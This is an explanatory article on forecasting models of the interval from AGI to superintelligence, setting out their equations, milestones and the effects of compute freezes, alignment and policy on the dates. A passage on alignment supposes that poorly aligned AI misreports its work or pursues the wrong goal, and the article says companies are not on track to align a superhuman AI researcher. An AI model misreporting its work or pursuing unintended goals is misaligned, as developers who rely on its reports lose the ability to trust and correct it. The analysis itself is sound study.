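# How compute growth, alignment and policy would change forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence

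## What do forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Many forecasts of when AGI and ASI will arrive are based on models in which AI progress comes from research. Researchers run experiments on computer chips to find better algorithms, and running better algorithms on more chips produces more capable AI. Progress may accelerate once AI does much of this research itself, so some forecasters expect ASI to follow AGI within a few years or even months.

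Published forecasts give very different dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make human AI researchers dispensable during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They work with the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Five months earlier, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put AGI at 2050. The gap arises partly because forecasters disagree about the speed of progress and partly because they predict different events under different conditions. These two causes are worth separating before asking how compute, alignment or policy would move the dates.

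### Dates, intervals and milestones

In this field, a "timeline" is the date at which AI reaches some milestone, while "takeoff" is the interval between an early milestone and ASI. Either can change without the other. A chip shortage in the late 2020s might delay AGI from 2030 to 2033 without changing a two-year takeoff. A rule against letting AI systems design their successors unsupervised might lengthen the takeoff without delaying AGI.

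Some models are suited only to forecasting dates. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, is limited to timelines because its model doesn't distinguish software engineering from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In that paper, METR measures takeoff from the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project has published takeoff probabilities measured from an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, so comparing the two directly means comparing intervals of different lengths.

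The exact tests for these milestones come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates progress from present-day AI to ASI. Each test is a thought experiment that places the future system in the present day.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replaces a company's entire coding staff | Matches the output of all the company's human coders working without AI, on 5% of the company's compute |
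| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Makes all human AI researchers obsolete | Shows the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher, on 1% of the compute, and also passes the AC test |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equals or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
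| ASI | Far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Does those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

A more intuitive test for the AC, from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), is whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

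"Twice as far above" has a precise meaning in the model. The AI Futures Project imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the human population in question, finds the percentile at which the AI would fall, and converts that percentile into standard deviations above the median. With *s* for the number of standard deviations, the condition for ASI is:

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)]

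ASI is three times as far above the median as the best human. If the best human at some task is four standard deviations above the median, ASI is twelve above it. Nobody could check that figure against real people, and the AI Futures Project itself calls its translation from AI research skill to general ability very rough. The dates for AC and SAR are therefore better supported than the date for ASI.

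The table has no row for AGI because the AI Futures Project uses the term only as a loose label for all the milestones together. TED-AI comes closest to the usual sense of AGI. Other forecasters have tied AGI to particular tests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition on Metaculus, a forecasting website, is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, but also too loose because an AI could meet it without being capable of long projects or original scientific insight. Wording alone can shift an answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

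The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz applies the word to a system that can fully automate AI research, so an SAR would count as a superintelligence. In the AI Futures Model, the SAR comes well before ASI.

The length of takeoff depends on the milestone from which it is measured. In January 2026, the Japanese technology editor 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the AI Futures Model's representative dates were May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for ASI. The forecasters have since moved to earlier dates, but these still illustrate the difference. Measured from AC, takeoff lasts 38 months. If, hypothetically, SAR arrived in May 2032 and TED-AI in January 2034, takeoff would last 26 months from SAR and six months from TED-AI. Forecasts of a three-year takeoff and a six-month takeoff could therefore describe the same sequence of events.

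### What compute means in these models

The models use compute, the computation that chips perform, in more than one way. Training compute is the computation used to train a particular AI model. Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas before and between large training runs. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, and it rises as algorithms and data improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and the AI Futures Model calculates ability from it.

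Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses growth rates from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate growth in effective compute. Each year, the compute available for training grows by a factor of about 3.6, and better software lets each unit of it do about 3.0 times as much, so hardware contributes slightly more than software. Together they increase effective compute by a factor of about 10.7 a year, or roughly one order of magnitude.

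Training compute and software efficiency are linked, because better software comes from experiments, and experiments need chips. A cut in the chip supply therefore reduces training compute at once and slows gains in software efficiency later. The AI workers need chips too, as the budgets in the table show. The AI Futures Project finds that most progress toward AGI comes from software in most of its simulations. It also finds that further gains in automated coding matter less and less after the AC arrives, because a company with almost unlimited coding labour still has limited compute for experiments.

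### The forecasts as they stand

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, chiefly because METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. They all now think an SAR will more likely than not arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. If no SAR existed when they wrote, and one arrives before TED-AI, then the gap between the two would be less than fourteen months in any scenario where TED-AI arrives before 2028.

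The authors approached the SAR date in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI research taste | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score | July or December 2027, depending on how much automation existed a year earlier |
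| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating process |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

The agreement among these rows is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them draw on the same few months of data from one company. The authors also acknowledge that staff may overrate the help they get from AI. The February date depends on which runs are included, and the predictions moved later when the authors kept only those that also fitted a smaller speed-up in May 2026. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

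Some of these forecasts are model outputs, and others also reflect the forecasters' own judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses "all-things-considered" for forecasts that adjust a model's output. February 2027 is a model output, whereas "likely in 2027" is an all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's parameters, gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because AI companies might turn to research that needs less compute.

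Others who have looked at the same evidence expect later dates than the November forecast. Zvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, whereas the November forecast relies heavily on evidence from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the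 most important evidence in METR's report.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a demanding kind of AGI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

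The panel's 2050 date is conditional. Multiplying by the 80% chance of the condition gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the panel's unconditional 50% date falls after 2050. These figures are approximate because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly. Definitions explain rather little of the gap between the panel's dates and the AI Futures dates. TED-AI requires more skill than the panel's AGI but less breadth, since it may miss 5% of remote jobs while the panel's AGI must cover every occupation of its kind. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about the speed of progress, and perhaps from the panel having answered before METR's report appeared. The 2050 date is for AGI and doesn't indicate how soon ASI would follow.

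### What "no substantial deliberate slowdown" leaves out

Lifland and colleagues make their SAR forecast conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the spring of 2026, the forecasting team Sentinel also assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, as well as no catastrophe, when it forecast that ASI would arrive between 2028 and 2050, with a median of 2039.

A forecast of this kind is a conditional probability, and turning it into a plain prediction takes two further estimates: how likely a slowdown is, and how likely the milestone would be if one occurred. The relation is:

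P(SAR in 2027) = P(SAR in 2027 | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(SAR in 2027 | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

With invented numbers, if a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, and an SAR in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, the overall chance of an SAR in 2027 is 45%. A forecaster could therefore consistently think that an SAR in 2027 is more likely than not without a slowdown, but less likely than not overall.

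The forecast excludes only "deliberate" delays. A shortage of chips, power or investment can still slow progress within it, because the model has terms for the growth of compute and labour. The forecast does not cover a company that stops training for a year until it has better safeguards, or a law or treaty that limits frontier training. It is less clear how large a delay has to be to count as "substantial", though a two-week pause would hardly qualify. The forecasters themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so their dates describe a world in which companies and governments ignore that advice. They also write that companies are not on track to align an SAR, that is, to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. Development in their baseline can therefore proceed to an SAR whether or not anyone has solved that problem.

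### Putting the missing variables in

For compute, alignment and policy, we can ask which term of the model each one changes and how far that change moves the forecast date.

Forecasting models already have terms for compute, so a forecaster can account for a faster or slower supply of chips by changing the growth rates of training compute and experiment compute and rerunning the model. Alignment usually has no term. It could enter as a safety requirement, a standard of evidence that developers must meet before they train or use a stronger system, which would add time between milestones. It could also draw researchers and chips away from capability work, or limit how much research a company delegates to an AI it cannot trust. Policy mostly acts through compute and alignment. For example, an export control changes a country's supply of chips, and a licensing law makes a safety requirement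 compulsory. A forecaster who entered the law and the requirement as separate delays would count the same months twice.

A delay to AGI need not delay superintelligence by the same amount, so the answer for each variable has to cover the interval between them as well as the date of AGI. Forecasters disagree about how the date and the interval are related. In the AI Futures Project's simulations of December 2025, early milestones tended to be followed by fast takeoffs, since the same parameters drive both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, doubted that this pattern would hold. He reasoned that if AGI came late, vast amounts of compute would have accumulated, and the first methods to reach AGI might use it so inefficiently that many easy improvements remained, in which case takeoff could be extremely fast.

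## How does a timeline model turn its inputs into dates?

Timeline models simulate the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. A forecaster chooses starting values and growth rates, runs the simulation, and reads the date when AI reaches a milestone such as the Automated Coder (AC). How far a chip shortage or a safety rule would move that date depends on which part of the loop it affects.

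### The earlier models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. Her "biological anchors" model has inputs for the price of computing, spending on training, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation required. Its median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Later models kept Cotra's idea that AI arrives when a growing supply of effective compute reaches a required level. But in her model AI does not help with the research, so the forecaster sets the rate of software progress in advance.

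Tom Davidson added the missing feedback in his Full Takeoff Model of 2023. He divided research into many tasks and let AI take over more of them as effective compute grew. Takeoff speed then depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate equations for the production of goods and services, for hardware research and for software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term. All three use the "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) form, which lets the modeller set how easily one input replaces another. Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early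 2030s.

Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), adds investors who respond to what AI earns. When AI automates more work, investment rises and pays for more chips, but "adjustment costs" make it expensive to expand capacity quickly. The model also calculates how best to divide compute between its uses. With its median settings, it gives AGI in 2034.

The AI Futures Model keeps the feedback between AI and software research but leaves out the wider economy. The forecasters estimate the required effective compute from trends in what AI can already do, rather than from a comparison with the brain.

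### Stage 1: automating coding

Two of the model's inputs are forecasts in their own right: how much compute the leading AI company will have in each future year, and how many people will work there. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Forecasters also set the model's parameters, of which METR counts 33. The quantity that drives everything else is effective compute:

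*E = C × S*

Here *E* is effective compute, *C* is training compute and *S* is software efficiency. Since *C* comes from the company's compute supply, most of the model calculates *S*.

The first stage runs from the present to the AC. The model treats coding as a range of tasks of varying difficulty, and AI becomes able to do each one when *E* reaches a certain level. For a task *i*:

*Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢAᵢ*

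*Gᵢ* is the total coding labour on task *i*, *Hᵢ* is the human labour, and *Aᵢ* is the compute the company gives to AI coders for that task. The efficiency *ηᵢ* is the labour each unit of this compute supplies. It is zero until AI can do the task, then rises as *E* grows. The company divides its people and compute among the tasks to get the most coding done.

The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as *E* grows by successive factors of ten. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so AI eventually does every coding task. METR calls that number somewhat arbitrary. In METR's simplified version of the model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it.

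The next equation adds up the labour on all the tasks:

*L = (∫ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)*

*L* is total coding labour, and the integral runs over all tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. The parameter *ρ* sets how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. The default value of −2 allows very little of this. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly and all the human coders move to the other half, total coding labour rises by a factor of about 2.8. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the factor is about 32. METR assumes that no task can make up for another, so its factors are only 2 and 10.

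Coding alone doesn't improve AI, because the code has to run. The model therefore combines coding labour with experiment compute:

*X = [αK^(ζr) + (1 − α)L^(λr)]^(1/r)*

*X* is experiment throughput, the rate at which the company completes experiments. *K* is experiment compute, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is its weight relative to labour. The exponents *ζ* and *λ* represent diminishing returns to compute and coding labour respectively. With *ζ* at its default of 0.65, ten times the experiment compute counts as only 4.5 times as much. With *λ* at about 0.5, four times the coding labour counts as twice as much, because people or AIs working in parallel cannot replace steps that have to happen one after another. *r* sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Its median estimate is −0.155, which makes them slightly dependent on each other.

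Because *r* is negative, more coding labour can raise *X* only up to a limit. As *L* grows without bound, the labour term shrinks to zero and *X* approaches *α^(1/r) × K^ζ*, which only more experiment compute can raise. The AC's effect on research depends on this limit, which the forecasters were very unsure of. In December 2025, their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to 201.

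METR's version has no such limit, because it multiplies powers of labour and compute together (a "Cobb-Douglas" function, the CES form with *r* at zero). Unlimited compute would therefore produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. METR argues that the choice of function has little effect on the results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant years.

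### Stage 2: automating research taste

The second stage runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). During this stage AI overtakes human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort is the product of taste and throughput:

*R = Q × X*

*R* is research effort and *Q* is the average research taste in the company. The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, which means they would make 3.7 times as much progress as the median researcher from the same experiments.

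Each tenfold increase in effective compute, *E*, moves the AI a fixed number of standard deviations up the human scale of taste, and each standard deviation multiplies its taste by a constant factor. The 99.9th percentile lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so an AI twice as far above it, at 6.2, would have a taste of about 13.7 if the pattern continued beyond the human range. In the model, this growth slows as AI nears an assumed limit on taste. As AI improves, it replaces the researchers it outperforms, starting with the weakest. The company's average taste rises slowly at first, then quickly once most of its judgement comes from AI.

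Research effort then raises software efficiency:

*dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)*

The left-hand side is the rate at which software efficiency increases, and *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *R/S^β*, so if research effort stays constant, percentage growth slows as software improves. With *β* at 0.5, a company whose software has become ten times as efficient needs about 3.2 times the research effort to maintain the same percentage growth. Across METR's plausible range for *β*, 0.3 to 1, the required increase is between twofold and tenfold.

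The new value of *S* raises *E*, which raises the number of automated tasks and the AI's taste, and the calculation starts again.

### Stage 3: the intelligence explosion

After the SAR, human researchers no longer contribute, and progress depends on how AI taste and compute grow. Whether taste alone could make progress accelerate depends on *k*, the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With compute and coding held constant, research effort rises in proportion to *S^k*, so the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to *S^(k − β)*. If *k* is greater than *β*, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. If *k* is smaller than *β*, each doubling takes longer, and continued acceleration requires more compute or better coding.

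With Lifland's parameters, 38% of the December 2025 simulations had a taste-only singularity. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Many simulations without a singularity still reached ASI fairly quickly because the company kept acquiring chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* instead holds experiment compute constant.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its model, making the last two stages somewhat slower. The earlier version applied each software improvement to the leading AI immediately, but a real company has to train an AI with the new methods before it benefits from them. The revised version simulates that training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It also lets forecasters test policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

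### From a threshold to a date

The equations produce a curve of effective compute over time. To get a date from it, the forecaster has to decide how much effective compute a milestone requires. If *E*(AC) is the amount required for the AC, the AC arrives at the first time *t* when:

*E(t) ≥ E(AC)*

The forecasters had to estimate *E*(AC) because no AC existed when they set it. They originally used the coding time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. They extended the trend in time horizons and judged what length would correspond to an AC. In August 2026 they added two methods. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

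A simple version of the uplift method shows how an extrapolated trend becomes a date. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. The time to the AC is:

*t = d × log₂[(u(AC) − 1) / (u(now) − 1)]*

Here *d* is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double, *u*(now) is present uplift and *u*(AC) is the uplift an AC would provide. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 5 months for *d*, 2 for *u*(now) and 20 for *u*(AC). These put the AC about 21 months away, in spring 2028.

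Small changes in these estimates move the date a lot. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about two months, which the forecasters lengthened to 3.5 because the latest AI in the survey was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. With that doubling time, the AC would arrive within 15 months. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for present uplift, 1.04, came from a METR study, and people who expected AI to help them may have been less likely to volunteer for it. If uplift started at 1.04 and his other estimates stayed the same, the AC would be about 44 months away.

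The full model uses the same evidence to set its automation curve, but it also lets the trend bend as compute growth changes and AI speeds up research. Each forecaster gives every uncertain parameter a range. A computer runs the model with many combinations of values drawn from those ranges and records the date when *E* crosses the threshold in each run. The median forecast is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The dates change when forecasters revise their estimates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), such revisions moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

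For later milestones, the model sets the threshold as a level of research taste and translates that level into general ability. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff speeds less than its AC dates, since few people have studied how AI progress would continue after AI automates research.

### Where compute, alignment and policy appear

The table lists the inputs that each model has for compute, alignment and policy.

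| Model | Compute inputs | Alignment inputs | Policy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Computation required, price of computing, spending on training | None | None |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Investment in chips, hardware research, compute for software research | None | None |
| GATE | Investment, adjustment costs, division of compute between uses | None | No separate variable, but users can try out interventions in an interactive version |
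| METR's simplified model | Growth of total compute | None | None |
| AI Futures Model | Separate amounts for training, experiments and AI coders | None | Reductions in compute, since August 2026 |

Alignment can affect the forecasts through the uplift trend, even with "None" in the alignment column. Engineers get less help from an AI that misreports its work or pursues the wrong goal, so poor alignment lowers measured uplift. Halstead, one of the forecasters, points out that the uplift trend should already include this effect. He also thinks alignment could become a bottleneck if it improves more slowly than technical skill, in which case the trend would slow before the AC. The model can't represent that slowdown.

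The model also does not include safety research. The company's compute goes to training, experiments and AI coders, so to set some aside for alignment, a forecaster would have to subtract it from one of these by hand. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead includes safety research as an explicit use of compute that competes with serving customers and advancing the frontier. Its model covers only the period from the AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and it uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that this period would last 1.5 years at full speed.

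As for policy, the forecasters settled on their no-slowdown condition only in August 2026. Until then, their supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none.

### A formula for rough comparisons

Few published runs isolate the effect of one variable on the time between AGI and ASI. For rough comparisons, a much simpler formula is enough:

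*T = D / (c + m × s)*

*T* is the number of years from AGI to ASI, and *D* is the distance between them in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Training compute grows by *c* orders of magnitude a year, and software efficiency would grow by *s* orders of magnitude a year without AI help. AI multiplies software progress by a factor of *m*. The formula follows from *E = C × S*. Effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so its growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of theirs.

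The baseline values are *D* = 4, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 5:

*T = 4 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.5) = 4/3 ≈ 1.33 years*

If AI did not speed up software research at all, *m* would be 1 and *T* would be 4 years. The values of *c* and *s* each represent growth by a factor of about 3.2 a year, close to Epoch's estimates for compute and software. The values chosen for *D* and *m* are illustrative. Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude separate AGI from ASI, and doubling *D* doubles *T*.

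*m* applies to software progress as a whole, so it is much smaller than the uplift in coding. In the AI Futures Model, twenty times as much coding labour counts as only about 4.5 times as much after diminishing returns. Experiment throughput rises by less than that because experiments also need compute.

A constant *m* hides acceleration. Suppose that *m* starts at 2 and doubles after each order of magnitude:

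| Part of the distance to ASI | *m* | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| First order of magnitude | 2 | 8.0 |
| Second | 4 | 4.8 |
| Third | 8 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 16 | 1.4 |

The total is about 17 months, nearly the same as the 16 months with a constant *m* of 5, but more of the progress comes late. After eight months, AI has covered half the distance if *m* is constant but only a quarter if *m* grows. If *m* grows, a government that waited for the halfway point before acting would have about four months left.

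A chip shortage would also slow software research, so anyone using the formula to model a shortage should reduce *s* or *m* as well as *c*. The formula has no separate symbols for alignment and policy, but both can change the existing ones. A rule that stopped AI from directing research would lower *m*, a limit on chips would lower *c*, and a mandatory wait between systems would add directly to *T*.

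### How much depends on judgement

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticises Cotra's and Davidson's models for assuming that a certain amount of brain-equivalent compute would lead to AGI, which nobody has demonstrated. Davidson's results depend mostly on his estimates of how fast AI will automate research and how far automation can go, which are similarly uncertain. The review adds that no one has systematically replicated either model or tried to find where it fails.

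The AI Futures Model avoids the comparison with the brain, but its extrapolated thresholds have a similar weakness. METR points to the parameter that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it can move the forecast date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR doubts that the time horizon is defined well enough for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely, and recommends more direct measures such as uplift.

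The forecasters accept much of this. They wrote in December 2025 that data supported only some of their parameter values and that the rest were intuitive guesses. They argue that every forecaster has to weigh many considerations, and that a model lets others see the weights and change them. They also argue that extrapolating trends has historically worked better than intuition alone. By August 2026 they had adopted uplift as their preferred method and found that it gave an AC date close to the ones from time horizons and revenue. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out the answers in advance, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

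The agreement between the three methods is fairly weak evidence for their forecasts, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the rest of the model, including its compute forecast, was the same each time. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before setting his uplift parameters. METR's eight-parameter version offers better support, because it uses neither time horizons nor a separate term for research taste and still forecasts that AI will automate 99% of AI research around 2032. But METR took some of its parameters from other timeline models, so the two are not fully independent.

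Agreement about the AC also doesn't imply agreement about takeoff, which depends more on how quickly AI research taste improves. In August 2026 Lifland set the slope of that improvement at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure AI research taste. They gave AI systems eight research problems and had each system design experiments and interpret the results while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. They counted a system as having twice the best expert's taste if it matched that expert's score with half the computing time. By this measure, the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the best expert's taste, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The taste of leading systems had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every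 14 months before.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put this faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date of ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on their problems, which used a single chip and had a clear score. It also leaves out choosing which problems to work on. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the two systems they tested scored about half as well, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The quality of the systems' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a new idea of the kind they called "invented".

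A single parameter can therefore move the date of ASI by more than a year and a half, further than many of the policies a forecaster might test would move it. Comparing two runs can still be informative when their dates are not, because many of the errors in the dates partly cancel if only the chip supply differs between the runs. In the simple formula, an error in *D* changes the length of takeoff but not the percentage by which slower compute growth extends it. An error in *m* does change that percentage, because growth in training compute provides half of all progress when *m* is 1 but only a sixth when *m* is 5.

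## How far would faster or slower compute growth move the dates?

More chips speed up AI progress directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better software. The direct effect arrives with the next training run, while the software improvements accumulate over years. It is hard to tell from past data how much the experiments matter, because AI companies have expanded their compute and research staff at the same time.

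### What happens if compute stops growing

Early in 2026, a developer of the AI Futures Model tested an extreme case in which training and experiment compute stop growing, but the company keeps its existing chips and its human workforce continues to grow. The developer used Kokotajlo's parameters in an unreleased version of the model and posted the results informally during an online discussion of a proposed ban on new data centres.

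| Compute growth | AC arrives | Time from AC to ASI | ASI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Early 2030 | 1.33 years | Mid-2031 |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years | Early 2035 |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years | 2044 or later |

Stopping compute growth in 2029 delays the AC by one year and makes the takeoff from the AC to ASI three times as long. Stopping it in 2027 delays the AC by nine years and makes the takeoff at least 3.75 times as long. The ASI dates come from adding the length of the takeoff to the AC date.

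These figures are given without a range and come from one forecaster, Kokotajlo, whose settings produce a fast takeoff. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, the median run took five years to get from AC to ASI even though compute kept growing. The baseline is also out of date. It puts the AC in 2030, but in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. The run still shows how the model responds to a loss of compute growth.

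### Why progress slows about fourfold

With the 2027 stop, the AC takes twelve years to arrive instead of about three. The developer reconstructed this slowdown by hand, leaving out AI's own contribution to research for simplicity.

Experiment compute was growing by a factor of about 3 a year, and the forecasters expected this to fall to about 2 by 2030 if AGI had not arrived. They expected growth in human labour to fall from a factor of about 2 a year to 1.5. From interviews and surveys, they estimated that ten times the experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort. Growth in compute therefore multiplies research effort each year by somewhere between:

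*2.5^log₁₀(2) ≈ 1.3* and *2.5^log₁₀(3) ≈ 1.55*

Labour contributes less. In the model, a hundred times as many human coders would only double research effort, and the developer raised this to a factor of three to allow for additional researchers. On that assumption, growth in human labour multiplies research effort by 1.1 to 1.2 a year. Taking values near the middle of each range, 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labour, the share of growth in research effort that comes from compute is:

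*ln(1.4) / [ln(1.4) + ln(1.15)] ≈ 0.7*

If experiment compute stops growing, research effort therefore grows at only 30% of its former rate, but software progress takes years to slow by the same proportion. In the model, software efficiency *S* grows at a rate of *R/S^β*, where *R* is research effort. Neither *R* nor *S* changes suddenly when compute stops growing, so software at first keeps improving at its old rate. Progress then slows because improvements keep getting harder to find and research effort no longer rises fast enough to compensate.

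If software was improving at a steady percentage rate before the stop, solving this equation gives its growth rate *t* years later as a fraction of the old rate:

*x(t) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7e^(−0.14t))*

The fraction is 76% after one year, 55% after three, 46% after five and 34% after twelve. It averages 49% over the twelve years, which is consistent with the developer's estimate that software progress would roughly halve.

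If software and training compute each used to provide about half of the growth in effective compute, freezing compute would remove training compute's contribution and halve software's. Progress would continue at a quarter of its old speed, so three years of progress would take twelve.

The hand calculation matches the full model less well for the later stop. It implies that the last 1.2 years of progress before the AC would take more than three years, whereas the full model gives 2.2 years. A likely reason is that the hand calculation leaves out the coding labour that AI is adding quickly by 2029. It also leaves out the model's cap on the gain in research effort from coding labour alone, which is a factor of 15, and this omission has the opposite effect. The developer thought that the two omissions roughly cancelled out for the 2027 stop.

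Researchers might also adapt to a freeze in ways that neither calculation includes. While compute is growing quickly, it can make sense to choose experiments that give answers soon, even if they use a lot of chips. With a fixed supply, researchers would have more reason to look for ideas they could test with fewer chips. The freeze would then slow progress less than past behaviour suggests, though researchers would still have made more progress with the extra chips.

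### Why the timing matters

A freeze stops the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones in use, so its effect depends on how much growth was still to come. In the baseline, the AC arrives about 3.2 years after the start of 2027. The company's experiment compute grows by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, so a freeze at the start of 2027 prevents a 9- to 34-fold increase before the AC arrives. A freeze at the start of 2029 prevents only a 2- to 4-fold increase, because most of the growth has already happened.

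Taking away existing chips would slow software progress much sooner than freezing compute growth. If a company lost 90% of its experiment compute overnight, its research effort would fall by a factor of 2.5, and its software progress would immediately slow by the same factor. By the formula above, a freeze would take about seven years to slow progress as much.

Forecasters who use the same model can therefore expect very different delays from the same freeze. Lifland and colleagues reported that in August 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. A freeze at the start of 2027 would come ten months before the AC on Kokotajlo's forecast and three years before it on Lifland's. Judging by the two model runs, the freeze might delay the AC by about a year on Kokotajlo's forecast and by most of a decade on Lifland's.

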